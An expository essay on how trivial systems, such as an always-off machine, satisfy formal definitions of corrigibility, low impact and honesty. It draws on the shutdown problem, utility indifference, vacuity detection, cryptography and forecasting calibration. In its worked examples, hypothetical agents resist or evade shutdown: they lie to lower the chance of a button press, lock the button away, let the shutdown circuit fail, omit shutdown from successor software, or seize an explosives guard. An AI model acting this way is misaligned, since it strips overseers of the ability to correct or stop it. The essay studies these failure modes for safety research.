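# Trivial systems that satisfy formal definitions of corrigibility, low impact, honesty and non-deception

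## What it means to meet a definition trivially

Researchers in AI safety write formal definitions of the properties they want AI systems to have. A formal definition here is a mathematical condition or measure that determines whether, or to what degree, each system in some model has the property. Systems that nobody had in mind often satisfy these definitions. Suppose an engineer wants a machine that people can stop, and writes down the requirement that whenever someone presses the button, the machine is off a second later. A machine that is always off meets this requirement, even though pressing the button has no effect on it.

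The always-off machine is a trivial system because it meets the formal definition for a reason unrelated to the intended property, which is the informal one the engineer wanted. Formal models often treat shutdown as a state that a system is in. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), for example, an action called OFF puts the system in a null state, which it never leaves and where it earns zero reward. A system that begins in such a state has already shut down, in the model's terms. An agent that starts up and heads straight for the off state is similar. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes such an agent as fairly safe but not very useful, since it shuts down instead of doing its tasks.

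The usual way to exclude trivial systems is to add a competence clause, a requirement that the system also do something useful. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, wants agents that shut down when a button is pressed, do not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursue goals competently. The always-off machine fails only the last requirement. Thornley's critic Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, keeps the competence clause but changes most of the rest (any request to shut down can replace the button, and an agent may encourage its own shutdown). Neither version specifies how much competence is enough. The missing threshold matters because Thorstad also argues that the proposed technical solutions sacrifice a good deal of performance for safety, and the always-off machine is the extreme case of that tradeoff.

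Four intended properties recur in this literature. A corrigible system lets the people responsible for it correct, alter or shut it down, and preferably helps them. A low-impact system does its task without changing the rest of the world in any way that matters. An honest system tells people the truth as far as it knows it. A non-deceptive system does not try to give people false beliefs, by lying or by other means. These properties overlap. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), who introduced the notion of corrigibility in *Corrigibility*, count not deceiving or manipulating the programmers as part of it.

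A formal definition picks out a set of systems or actions, and it can go wrong by admitting too much or too little. One formula can do both. Soares and colleagues consider an agent that might manipulate its programmers into leaving the shutdown button alone. They compare an action a⁻ with an alternative a*. Write v(a) for the value of an action by the agent's own goals if nobody presses the button, and p(a) for the probability that somebody does:

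v(a*) > v(a⁻) and p(a*) > p(a⁻)

So a⁻ has a downside for the agent and makes a press less likely, which seems to describe spending resources to keep people away from the switch. But an agent may also spend extra effort to ensure that a new subordinate program will accept correction, and this may reassure the programmers and so make a press less likely. That effort fits the formula but manipulates nobody. A lie that has no downside for the agent does not fit, because the first inequality fails. Soares and colleagues state that the formula is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. They need only one manipulative action of this form to show that an agent with too small a reward for shutting down would take it.

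A definition that admits trivial systems is too broad, but tightening it to keep them out risks excluding systems that should qualify. For example, requiring a high level of competence would exclude a slow machine that obeyed every command.

### Conditions and measures

Some formal definitions are conditions that a system either meets or fails. One system that meets the condition but lacks the intended property is enough to show that the definition is wrong. Other definitions are measures that give each system a number. A measure can still be useful despite some odd scores in the middle of its range, at least if people use it to look for the best system. It fails if it has a degenerate optimum, which is a system that scores highest but lacks the intended property.

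Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, supply a good case. They give an AI a utility function, meaning a function that assigns each outcome a number, which the agent maximizes on average:

U = u − μR

Here u rewards the task, R is an impact measure (a number for how much the AI changes the world), and μ sets the weight of R relative to u. They measure the change against a baseline, the world in which the AI was never turned on. An AI that stays off reproduces this baseline, so its R is zero, the lowest possible value.

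Armstrong and Levinstein devote part of their paper to making sure that the AI's impact is not too low. The term u acts as a competence clause, but the penalty can outweigh it. Suppose that u runs from 0 to 1, that the lowest-impact way of doing the task has an R of 0.05, and that μ is 100. Doing the task then scores at most 1 − 5 = −4 and doing nothing scores 0, so the agent does nothing. If μ is 10, the task scores up to 0.5 and the agent does it, but the agent also tolerates ten times as much disturbance for the same gain in u. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, expect this difficulty in setting the penalty wherever ordinary actions have large and chaotic consequences. A heavy penalty stops the agent from acting at all, while a light one allows harm that the measure cannot distinguish from those chaotic consequences.

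A switched-off machine does have a low impact in the literal sense, so a measure that classes it as low-impact is correct. But Armstrong and Levinstein want an AI that makes a few more paperclips or filters a few more messages and otherwise disturbs nothing, and the idle machine does none of that work. One can similarly define safety alone, accept that inert systems are safe, and ask for usefulness separately. This is a respectable position, but even a good definition of safety then leaves open whether anything useful can meet it.

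### Vacuous satisfaction

Many conditions have the form "whenever A, then B". In logic, such a statement is false only if A happens without B, so if A never happens, the statement is true whatever B is. A clerk who received no letters today can truthfully report having answered every letter that came, and also having burned every one. This is called vacuous satisfaction, and engineers who verify hardware designs have automatic checks for it.

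The always-off machine passes because B (being off) always holds. This is not quite vacuous, since people do press the button and so A happens. If the engineer rewrites the requirement as "whenever the machine is running and someone presses the button, the machine stops", it passes vacuously because it never runs.

A machine that runs at full power but has locked its shutdown button in a vault meets the requirement in a much worse way. Nobody can press the button, so A never happens and the requirement always holds. A competence clause will not exclude this machine, because it may be extremely competent. Excluding it takes a separate ban on preventing the press. Soares and colleagues include such a ban, as does Thornley.

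Thorstad narrows the problem further, to agents that shut down on request in circumstances where their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably final. If this is a requirement on what an agent actually does, any agent that never gets into such circumstances meets it vacuously, even a chess program that ignores every request to stop. That doesn't matter for Thorstad's purpose, which is to assess arguments about existential risk, because the chess program poses no such risk. But the requirement would not work as a general definition of shutdownability.

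### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists encountered the idle system decades earlier and can say precisely which requirements it meets. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, divided the properties one might prove about a program into safety properties, which state that something will not happen, and liveness properties, which state that something must happen. One of Lamport's safety properties is partial correctness, which means that a program given the right input never stops without having produced the right output. A program that loops forever has this property because it never stops, but it lacks the matching liveness property, termination.

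Alpern and Schneider (1985) made the distinction exact in *Defining Liveness*. They model a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states and a property P as a set of runs.

- P is a safety property if every run outside P goes irreparably wrong at some definite point. For each run σ not in P there is a number i such that the first i states of σ, continued in any way whatever, give a run outside P.
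- P is a liveness property if no finite beginning is hopeless. For each finite sequence of states α there is a continuation β such that α followed by β is in P.

They also prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. "Off within a second of every press" is a safety property because an observer can detect a violation one second after a press. "Off eventually after every press" is a liveness property because no finite observation can rule out that the system will turn off later.

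*Composing Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1993) remarks that a system that does nothing satisfies any safety property, so liveness properties are needed to rule out trivial implementations. This holds for safety properties that constrain only the system, a condition also defined in the paper, but not for all safety properties. In the paper's model, each step of a run belongs to an agent, and each agent is part of either the system or its environment. If a run violates a safety property, there is a first step after which no continuation can satisfy the property. The property constrains only the system if the starting state never violates it and one of the system's agents always takes that step. A system that never changes anything takes no such step, so none of its runs violates the property.

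Without that condition, idleness can be dangerous. Lindner and colleagues note that a system driving a car on a highway will probably crash if it does nothing. "No collision" is a safety property by Alpern and Schneider's definition, because a collision happens at a definite moment and no later event undoes it, but another driver or the car's own momentum may cause the collision. Shutting down can be dangerous too. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent constructing a building, which could endanger people nearby if it let go of its heavy machinery as soon as it received a shutdown signal. Even "finish a useful task by noon" is a safety property, since anyone can check at noon whether the task is done. An idle machine violates it once noon passes, even though the machine has taken no action.

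A system that does nothing is therefore guaranteed to satisfy a requirement only if the requirement forbids acts by the system itself. Unfortunately, most of the properties in question are naturally written this way, as rules such as "never state a falsehood" or "never resist correction".

Adding a liveness property does not always help, either. A program that halts at once satisfies termination. Alpern and Schneider describe a large family of liveness properties, called "leads-to", in which every event of one kind is eventually followed by an event of another. They note that such a property holds on a run where neither event occurs, so "Every request eventually gets an answer" is true of a machine that cannot receive requests. A competence clause has to require something that the system cannot escape by avoiding the trigger.

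Failures of liveness are also hard to catch. Abadi and Lamport (1994), in *Open Systems in TLA*, describe two processes that start with the value 0 and keep copying each other. Each satisfies the condition that its value will eventually be 1 if the other's eventually is, yet together they stay at 0 forever. Abadi and Lamport call such violations "sins of omission", which occur at no particular instant.

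One assumption in this older work does not carry over to the shutdown problem. Abadi and Lamport treat the environment as the part of the world that the system cannot control. For example, a program cannot stop its user from pressing two keys at once. A specification can therefore excuse the program whenever the user does so, with no risk that the program will cause the key presses in order to be excused. That risk is what makes the shutdown problem difficult, since the agents that Soares and colleagues worry about could disable the button or persuade the programmers not to press it.

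### What a definition is for

The harm a trivial case does depends on how people use the definition. Thornley expects a solution to the shutdown problem to consist of conditions on an agent's preferences, a proof that these conditions lead to shutdownable behaviour, and a regimen for training agents to meet them. These cover the main uses of a definition, which are to clarify a concept, certify a system, and provide a training target.

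A trivial case mostly helps when the goal is to clarify a concept. Soares and colleagues study the shutdown button as a small model in which to begin to understand corrigibility, with no plan to attach buttons to real agents, and they present their own failed proposals as instructive. Alpern and Schneider think it naive to hope for a proof that a definition of liveness is correct, because "good things" are not well defined, so they argue from examples. They reject a rival definition because it leaves out the leads-to properties, and they ask anyone who wants a narrower definition to produce a property that fits theirs but does not seem to be liveness.

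A proof of corrigibility remains valid if it also covers a machine that is always off, and that machine will harm nobody because nobody would buy it. But the certificate alone doesn't show that a system is corrigible, since a useful system could also meet the definition without having the property. Trivial systems can, however, make an impossibility claim false. For example, a powerful agent that turns itself off at once is a counterexample to "No powerful agent can be shutdownable". Thornley's theorems therefore concern agents that are discriminating and patient enough to be useful. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* likewise proves that maximizing a single reward cannot secure all five of Soares and colleagues' criteria across a certain class of environments, and the last of those criteria requires competence.

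A definition that can be met trivially does the most damage in training, because training selects for whatever scores well, and a trivial system may well be the easiest to find. Developers can at least see when their agent does nothing, but a system that exploits a gap in the definition's wording may look fine. Soares and colleagues consider an agent that would gain from its programmers' false beliefs and is penalized for deception, as formally defined. The penalty gives the agent an incentive to find ways of influencing those beliefs that the definition doesn't cover. Soares and colleagues regard code that runs such a search as dangerous, even if everyone expects the search to fail.

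## Trivial cases in other fields, 1949 to 2014

An encryption machine that always sends "0" reveals nothing about the message to an eavesdropper or to the recipient. Cryptographers excluded this machine with a competence clause, which requires that the recipient be able to recover the message. Their clause works unusually well, partly because it is exact.

### Cryptography

Claude Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), treated secrecy as a matter of probabilities. A sender encrypts a message m with a secret key and sends the result, the ciphertext c, over a line that an eavesdropper can read. The eavesdropper already has some idea of how likely each message is. The system has perfect secrecy if seeing the ciphertext never changes those probabilities:

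P(m | c) = P(m) for every message m and every ciphertext c that can occur

The constant machine meets this condition. Shannon kept it out through the definition of a secrecy system, which was a set of reversible transformations, one for each key, so that anyone with the key could recover the message. Cryptographers now usually write this as a separate condition, called correctness. For every key k and message m, decrypting must undo encrypting:

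Dec_k(Enc_k(m)) = m

Either condition is easy to meet alone. The constant machine has secrecy without any key, and a machine that sends the message unencrypted has correctness without one. Meeting both requires at least as many keys as messages, so the key for a long file has to be about as long as the file. To see why, take any ciphertext c that the eavesdropper might see. Secrecy requires that every message still be possible, so for each message some key turns it into c. Correctness requires that no key turn two different messages into c, so each message needs a different key. Shannon's theorem about key length depends on the competence clause, here correctness, since the constant machine would otherwise be a counterexample.

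Keys that long are impractical, and Goldwasser and Micali (1984), in *Probabilistic Encryption*, considered an eavesdropper with limited computing power instead. Their definition, semantic security, requires that whatever such an eavesdropper can work out about a message from its ciphertext, someone could work out almost as well without it. In a modern form, for every efficient program A there is an efficient program A′ such that, for any way of choosing messages and any fact f(m) about them, the difference

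Pr[A(public key, Enc(m)) = f(m)] − Pr[A′(public key) = f(m)]

is at most negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as the key gets longer. The constant machine passes again. A′ can write down the "0" for itself and then run A. Goldwasser and Micali therefore still needed correctness, and their cryptosystems include a decryption algorithm that recovers the message.

Semantic security also excludes some systems that looked respectable. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt with a published key and only its owner can decrypt. Suppose a client only ever sends a broker "buy" or "sell", and encryption always turns the same message into the same ciphertext. An eavesdropper can encrypt both words with the published key and see which result matches. Encryption therefore has to involve chance. Goldwasser and Micali's own scheme encrypts a single bit b as

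c = Y^b · r² mod n

where r is a fresh random number, n is the product of two secret primes, and Y is a number that is not a square modulo n but that a standard quick test cannot tell from one. A 0 becomes a square and a 1 becomes a non-square. The owner of the primes can easily tell which is which, and Goldwasser and Micali proved the scheme secure on the assumption that nobody else can do so efficiently.

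Several rival definitions soon appeared. In *The Notion of Security for Probabilistic Public-key Cryptosystems*, Sloan (1986) compared three very different ones, two by Goldwasser and Micali and one by Andrew Yao. Micali, Rackoff and Sloan later published a proof that the three are equivalent, and took this as evidence that the field had found the right formalization. The proof is good evidence about secrecy, but it would not have revealed the problem with the constant machine, which satisfies all three definitions.

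### Hardware verification

Cryptographers all rely on a handful of definitions, so they could deal with the constant machine once. Chip designers write new specifications for every design, so they need a way to find trivial passes each time. They use a model checker, a program that checks whether a specification holds on every possible run of a design. A typical specification is "whenever there is a request, an acknowledgement eventually follows". If the specification fails, the model checker produces a run that shows the fault, but if it passes, an ordinary model checker reports only the pass, so the engineer cannot tell whether it passed only because there were no requests.

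Beer and colleagues (1997), at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa, reported that about 20% of specifications typically passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. In their experience, a vacuous pass always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the environment. The figure comes from working practice rather than a controlled count, but the specifications were short formulas written by professionals about systems they had designed themselves.

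Beer and colleagues' definition of vacuity covers more than triggers that never happen. A pass is vacuous in their sense if some part of the formula could be replaced with anything and the formula would still hold. Since nobody can try every replacement, they found a shortcut for a limited class of formulas, and Kupferman and Vardi (1999), in *Vacuity Detection in Temporal Model Checking*, extended it to a much larger logic. The model checker replaces one part of the formula with "true" or "false", whichever makes the whole formula harder to satisfy, and runs again. If the harder formula also holds, the original part was irrelevant. In the example, replacing "an acknowledgement eventually follows" with "false" gives "there is never a request". A design that satisfies this new formula passed the original one vacuously.

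The same procedure detects both of the bad shutdown machines described earlier. The requirement was that whenever someone presses the button, the machine is off a second later.

- For the machine that is always off, replace "someone presses the button" with "true". The harder requirement is that the machine is off at every moment from the first second on, and it passes.
- For the machine with its button locked in a vault, replace "the machine is off a second later" with "false". The harder requirement is that nobody ever presses the button, and the machine passes that too.

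The check does not exclude every useless machine. A machine that switches on, sits idle and turns off when someone presses the button fails both of the harder requirements, so its pass is not vacuous. Kupferman and Vardi's method also produces a run on which the formula holds non-vacuously, which an engineer can then inspect. The idle machine's run would look good, so only a competence clause excludes the machine.

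Vacuity checks also produce false alarms. In *Vacuity in practice*, Ben-David, Copty and colleagues cite studies in which engineers did not regard every detected vacuity as a problem, and note that some definitions of vacuity need very slow detection algorithms. They propose checking for a narrower fault, in which the triggering condition never occurs. This check is faster and still detects the locked vault, but it misses the always-off machine, whose trigger does occur.

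### Forecasting

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast, on about 20% of the days with a 20% forecast, and so on. Write c_s for the forecast on day s, and ā(c_s) for the frequency of rain over all days with that same forecast. The calibration score after t days is

K = (1/t) Σ (c_s − ā(c_s))²

with the sum running over the t days, and a calibrated forecaster has a K close to 0. Foster and Hart (2023) give an example in which it rains every other day. One forecaster announces 100% and 0% on the right days, while another announces 50% every day. Both have a K of 0.

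The second forecaster has to know how often it rains, but Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster can be calibrated without knowing even that. In their game, Nature picks the weather and the forecaster picks a method. A forecaster who uses no randomness loses, because Nature can make it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%. Every forecast is then off by at least 0.5, and K never drops below 0.25. But a forecaster who randomizes can bring the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies as close together as desired, whatever the weather.

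Several proofs of this exist. The idea is easiest to see in a simplified version of the one in *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* (Foster, 1999). The forecaster divides the scale from 0% to 100% into ten bands, always announces the midpoint of a band, and records whether it rained on the days each midpoint was announced. A band has a surplus if it rained on a larger share of those days than the top of the band, and a shortfall if it rained on a smaller share than the bottom. If some band has neither, the forecaster announces the midpoint of that band.

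Otherwise every band has either a surplus or a shortfall. The lowest band must have a surplus, since it cannot rain on fewer than 0% of days, and the highest must have a shortfall, since it cannot rain on more than 100%. So there must be a band with a surplus directly below a band with a shortfall. The forecaster picks one of these two at random, each with a probability inversely proportional to its error.

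Suppose that the forecaster has announced 65% on 100 days, of which 80 were rainy. The top of that band is 70%, so the surplus is 80 − 70 = 10 days. The forecaster has also announced 75% on 50 days, of which 30 were rainy, and the shortfall is 35 − 30 = 5 days. The rule is then to announce 65% with probability 1/3 and 75% with probability 2/3. If it rains, announcing 65% increases the surplus by 0.3, and announcing 75% reduces the shortfall by 0.3. Now consider the sum of the squared errors. To first order, its expected change is

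2 · 10 · 0.3 · 1/3 − 2 · 5 · 0.3 · 2/3 = 2 − 2 = 0

If it stays dry, the changes are 0.7 in the opposite directions and they cancel too. The weather cannot depend on the random choice, so it cannot push the errors up. Only the square of the daily step remains, and that is at most 1. After t days the squared errors therefore add up to at most about t on average, and a typical error is at most about √t days. That is 100 days out of 10,000, and the share keeps shrinking over time. Narrower bands make the forecasts more exact.

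The forecaster in this proof uses only past forecasts and past rain, and would do equally well with stock prices or coin flips. A good calibration score is therefore no evidence of knowledge. Foster and Hart say that the theorem casts some doubt on calibration as a standard. Sandroni (2003), in *The Reproducible Properties of Correct Forecasts*, showed that the problem extends well beyond calibration. If a test ends after a fixed number of days and a forecaster who knows the true probabilities would very likely pass it, then some randomizing forecaster who knows nothing would very likely pass it too.

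Statisticians already had a better measure, the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened (1 for rain, 0 for none). It equals K + R, where R, the refinement score, measures how much the weather varied among days with the same forecast. In the alternating example, the forecaster who always announces 50% has an R of 0.25 and the informed forecaster has an R of 0. R alone would be no better than K, because a forecaster who is always wrong, announcing 0% before every rainy day and 100% before every dry one, also has an R of 0. A good measure needs both parts, just as secrecy and correctness are both needed. Foster and Hart add a procedure called calibeating, which removes the calibration error from an existing forecaster's announcements without losing the refinement.

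The Brier score, however, has no natural pass mark. A score of 0.25 may come from an ignorant forecaster or from an excellent one predicting fair coin flips.

### Consciousness

Unlike the cryptographers, engineers and forecasters, the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi did not agree that his trivial cases were trivial. His integrated information theory assigns every physical system a number, Φ, that measures the information the whole system has beyond its parts. Tononi and Koch (2015) identify the level of consciousness with the highest value of Φ, so a larger Φ means more consciousness.

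In *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)* (2014), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson looked for a simple system with an enormous Φ. He used a simplified version of an earlier definition of Φ. To calculate it, one splits the n components of a system into two groups, A and B. One sets the components of A at random, keeps those of B fixed, lets the system take one step, and measures how many bits of uncertainty this produces in B. One then does the same in the other direction and adds the two numbers. Φ is this sum for the split where the sum is smallest relative to the size of the smaller group.

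Aaronson's system multiplies a list of n numbers by a fixed matrix, with arithmetic modulo a large prime p. This amounts to evaluating a polynomial at n points, which is how the error-correcting codes on compact discs work. Every group of outputs depends on every group of inputs as strongly as possible, so every split loses a great deal. After a small change to the matrix to avoid ties between splits, Aaronson obtained

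Φ = (n/2) log₂ p

which is half of all the information in the system. With n around 10¹⁴, which Aaronson thought existing computers could manage, this would exceed any plausible value for a human brain. In this report's terms the system is a degenerate optimum. One might object that no real circuit connects each component to billions of others. Aaronson replied that an expander graph, a sparse network with perhaps three wires per gate that still mixes information thoroughly, would do nearly as well, though without calculating its Φ in full.

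Tononi answered with a fourteen-page essay, *Why Scott should stare at a blank wall and reconsider*. According to Aaronson's *Giulio Tononi and Me*, Tononi accepted that such a network is conscious and introduced the now-famous example of a flat square grid of XOR gates (simple circuits that output 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1), which he said would be conscious too. Aaronson estimated the grid's Φ at about √n, which grows without limit, whereas the Φ of a single row of gates stays small however long the row is.

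Tononi kept the definition and gave up the intuition that a grid cannot be conscious. He argued that common sense can be wrong, as it was when people believed the Sun went round the Earth, and that a theory of consciousness should answer to established facts. For example, people lose consciousness without their cerebral cortex but hardly notice the loss of their cerebellum, which has more neurons. Tononi also argued that staring at a blank wall is a richer experience than it seems, full of positions and distances, and that a grid has the right structure to produce it. Tononi and Koch describe testing the theory where people are confident about consciousness, such as under anaesthesia, and then extrapolating to unclear cases such as newborns and machines.

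Aaronson replied that nobody has an independent definition of consciousness to check Φ against, only clear examples of what the word means. If a new thermometer shows that boiling water is colder than ice, the thermometer is wrong, because boiling water is part of what people mean by "hot". Tononi could say that the grid is not a clear example. But Aaronson also pointed out that Tononi treats the cerebellum's lack of consciousness as evidence for the theory. If common sense can establish that the cerebellum has no separate consciousness of its own, it is hard to see why it cannot also settle whether the grid is conscious. This second reply seems better, since it does not depend on any particular view about the meaning of words.

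The dispute continues. Pautz (2018) describes critics who see an absurdity where proponents see an interesting discovery. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, take a middle position. They propose describing a state of consciousness with several quantities, such as the average of Φ, how much the contents change over time, and how complex their structure is. A large grid of inactive gates scores high only on average Φ. Its experience would be an empty, unchanging space, which they consider minimal. They conclude that the grid challenges Φ and not the whole theory. This is a real repair, but it gives up Tononi and Koch's claim that Φ measures the level of consciousness, and it still leaves the grid with a little consciousness, which Barrett and colleagues admit is counterintuitive.

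They also raise the more basic problem that the formula for Φ applies only to a system whose next state depends only on its present state, at every scale of description, and brains do not meet this condition. On their account, Φ has no definite value for a brain, so it cannot yet be used to compare a brain with a grid.

### Carnap on replacing a vague concept

How far may a formal definition depart from the concept it replaces? The philosopher Rudolf Carnap (1950), in *Logical Foundations of Probability*, gave an answer that leaves some room for both Aaronson and Tononi. Carnap called the replacement of a vague concept with an exact one "explication" and proposed four criteria for the new concept:

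- Similarity. People can use it in most of the cases where they used the old one, though considerable differences are acceptable.
- Exactness. Explicit rules fix its use and connect it with other scientific concepts.
- Fruitfulness. It allows people to state many general laws or prove many theorems.
- Simplicity. It is as simple as the other three criteria permit.

Carnap's example is the word "fish", which once covered whales. Zoologists introduced a narrower concept that left whales out, and this was an improvement because the remaining animals have much more in common. So fruitfulness can outweigh the drawback of departing from ordinary usage. Carnap held that an explication is more or less satisfactory, never simply correct or incorrect. He also wanted people to clarify the old concept with informal explanations and examples before formalizing it, since otherwise nobody can tell what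 the new concept should resemble.

On this view, Tononi may call the grid conscious, just as zoologists stopped calling the whale a fish, provided that Φ proves useful elsewhere. Its supporters cite an index that measures the complexity of the brain's electrical response to a magnetic pulse. The index is reliably lower in deep sleep and anaesthesia, and doctors use it to assess brain-injured patients. Barrett and colleagues credit integrated information theory with inspiring this work, but they insist that the index is a proxy for Φ and not an approximation to it, and that rival theories can arguably explain the same results. The index's successes therefore can't be credited to Φ, the formula that classifies the grid as conscious. Semantic security does much better by Carnap's criteria, because cryptographers have proved many theorems using the definition itself.

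### Lakatos on replying to a counterexample

Carnap did not describe what people do when a counterexample arrives. The philosopher Imre Lakatos did, in *Proofs and Refutations*, which appeared in four parts in 1963 and 1964. It is a classroom dialogue about Euler's conjecture that every polyhedron satisfies

V − E + F = 2

where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. For a cube this is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. The teacher presents a proof. Remove one face, stretch the rest flat, cut it into triangles and take these away one at a time while keeping count. Then the students produce counterexamples, and they argue about how to reply.

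- Surrender. A cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. One student concludes that the conjecture is false and that they should abandon it.
- Monster-barring. Another student denies that the hollow cube is a polyhedron at all, and redefines polyhedra as surfaces, so that the hollow cube becomes two of them. Two tetrahedra joined along an edge then give 6 − 11 + 8 = 3, and the student needs yet another definition.
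- Exception-barring. A third student accepts the counterexamples as polyhedra but restricts the conjecture to a safe area, such as convex polyhedra, which have no dents, holes or hollows.
- Monster-adjustment. A star-shaped solid with twelve five-pointed stars as its faces gives 12 − 30 + 12 = −6. If one sees the same solid as having sixty triangular faces, it gives 32 − 90 + 60 = 2, and the counterexample disappears.
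- Lemma-incorporation. A solid picture frame gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. The teacher looks for the step of the proof that fails, finds that one cannot stretch the frame flat after removing a face, and makes that step a condition of the theorem.

Lakatos preferred lemma-incorporation. Monster-barring protects the conjecture from any counterexample, and one student mockingly proposes to define a polyhedron as anything for which the formula holds. Exception-barring is more honest but tends to restrict the theorem too much, since many non-convex polyhedra satisfy the formula. Lemma-incorporation shows why the formula fails for the counterexample and how far the theorem extends.

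A formal definition involves a conjecture too, namely that every system that meets it has the intended property. Tononi's argument about the blank wall is then monster-adjustment, an attempt to reinterpret the grid so that it no longer counts against the theory. Shannon's requirement that encryption be reversible excludes the constant machine, but it is closer to an incorporated lemma than to monster-barring, because the proof about key length uses reversibility at a definite step. Lemma-incorporation requires a proof to examine. Someone who has a definition but no theorem that depends on it can still add a clause for each new trivial system, but has much less basis for judging whether the clause is the right one.

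## The first definitions of corrigibility, 2010 to 2019

In the first formal work on corrigibility, Soares and colleagues listed the properties they wanted a corrigible agent to have, proposed a utility function, and proved which of those properties it satisfied.

The first definitions of corrigibility were informal. They described a corrigible agent as one that accepts correction and does not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It also tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least reports the damage. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it modifies itself or builds new systems, so any agent it creates must be corrigible too. An agent that is always off meets these conditions quite well, at least until something needs repairing, because none of them requires useful work.

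The formal list is narrower because it covers only shutdown, but it does require the agent to do work. It uses two utility functions. U_N covers normal operation and is the programmers' first attempt to write down their goals, while U_S rewards shutting down. The problem is to combine them into one utility function, U, that meets five requirements, each of which rules out a different bad agent.

| What U must do | An agent this excludes |
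|---|---|
| Give an incentive to shut down when someone presses the button | One that leaves the button alone and ignores it |
| Give no incentive to prevent a press | One that locks the button in a vault |
| Give no incentive to press the button or cause a press | One that presses its own button as soon as it starts |
| Give an incentive to build other agents only insofar as they obey shutdown commands | One that builds a successor without a button, then obediently shuts down |
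| Otherwise maximize U_N | One that does nothing |

The last requirement is a very strict competence clause, because an agent that must maximize U_N cannot devote any resources to other purposes. Thornley later required only that an agent pursue goals competently. The stricter requirement causes problems discussed below.

The formal list also leaves out the duty to repair a broken button. Its requirements concern incentives, so checking them means knowing the agent's utility function, or at least assuming that it has one. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) preferred a definition based on behaviour, partly because people can test behaviour without access to an agent's internals.

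Not everyone accepts the ban on causing a press. Soares and colleagues feared that an agent unable to reach its own button might do deliberate harm so that people would press it. Goldstein (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, considers this danger less serious and defends agents that aim to be shut down, which the 2015 list excludes as failures, as useful safety devices. Such an agent would press its button if given access to it. If it became capable of escaping human control, it would therefore turn itself off, which would also warn people about its abilities.

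### A fixed reward for shutting down

Soares and colleagues worked with a model in which the agent acts once, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. The simplest U scores the outcome by U_N if nobody presses the button, and gives a fixed reward c for shutting down if somebody does. They proved that this U gives the agent a reason to manipulate people if c is too low or too high.

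Suppose that the agent gets a utility of 100 from its work if the programmers don't press the button and c if they do, and that they are 50% likely to press it. The agent can tell a lie that reduces the chance of a press to 10% but lowers the 100 to 95. Its expected utility is 0.5 · 100 + 0.5c if it is honest and 0.9 · 95 + 0.1c if it lies, so it lies whenever c is below 88.75. Now suppose that the agent can instead alarm the programmers, which raises the chance of a press to 90% and also lowers the 100 to 95. It does so whenever c is above 101.25.

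Setting c to 100 prevents both. But the range of safe values shrinks as manipulation gets easier, and it shifts as the agent's prospects change. If the agent wins a lottery and its prospects rise to 1,000, a reward of 100 for shutting down is far too low. The programmers would have to keep adjusting c while the agent runs, and the agent would have a stake in their choice.

### Utility indifference

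The solution that Soares and colleagues examined automatically adjusts the reward for shutting down as the agent's prospects change. Armstrong (2010) proposed it in *Utility indifference*, using the example of a guard ready to blow up an AI at the first sign of defection. A clever AI would try to take control of the guard or the explosives. Armstrong suggested changing the AI's utility function so that it valued being blown up exactly as much as not being blown up. The AI might still defect, but it would probably leave the explosives alone, since a plan with fewer steps is less likely to fail.

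Making the AI certain that the explosives will never go off could have a similar effect. *AI indifference through utility manipulation* rejects this approach because the AI would then believe something impossible. It would also still prefer not to explode, and might act to restore its original beliefs.

In the version by Soares and colleagues, the agent receives U_N if nobody presses the button. If somebody does, it receives U_S plus a compensating term f(a), which depends on its first action a. Write N(a) for the expected value of U_N after action a, given that nobody presses, and S(a) for the expected value of U_S after a, given that somebody does. Then

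f(a) = N(a) − S(a)

The first part pays the agent for everything it loses through the press. The second part takes away whatever it would gain from U_S. If p is the probability of a press after action a, the expected value of U is

(1 − p) · N(a) + p · (S(a) + N(a) − S(a)) = N(a)

The probability p no longer appears. In the earlier example, honesty now scores 100, and both the lie and the provocation score 95, so the agent is honest. After the button is pressed, the second action cannot change f(a), so the agent chooses that action by U_S alone and shuts down.

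The formula also shows that, before any press, the agent makes the same choices as a U_N-maximizer that is certain nobody will ever press the button. Armstrong's approach produces this behaviour without giving the agent that false belief.

That behaviour includes neglecting the shutdown circuit. Suppose the agent's output is worth 100 and maintaining the circuit reduces that value by 1. U_S is 0 if the machine stops cleanly and −1,000 if it keeps running after someone presses the shutdown button.

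| | Nobody presses | Somebody presses |
|---|---|---|
| Agent repairs the circuit | 99 | 0 + (99 − 0) = 99 |
| Agent lets it fail | 100 | −1,000 + (100 + 1,000) = 100 |

The agent scores 99 with the circuit and 100 without it, whether or not anyone presses the button, so it lets the circuit fail. A penalty of a million would make no difference, because the compensating term cancels it. If corrigibility meant only that the chance of a press has no influence on an agent's choices, this agent would count as perfectly corrigible even though no one could turn it off.

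The requirement on new agents fails in the same way. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that writes the software for the heavy machinery on a building site. Making the machinery obey a shutdown command takes slightly more work. If that work lowers the agent's utility by 1, the agent again compares 99 with 100 and leaves the shutdown command out. They prove that this happens however small the loss and however badly the result scores under U_S.

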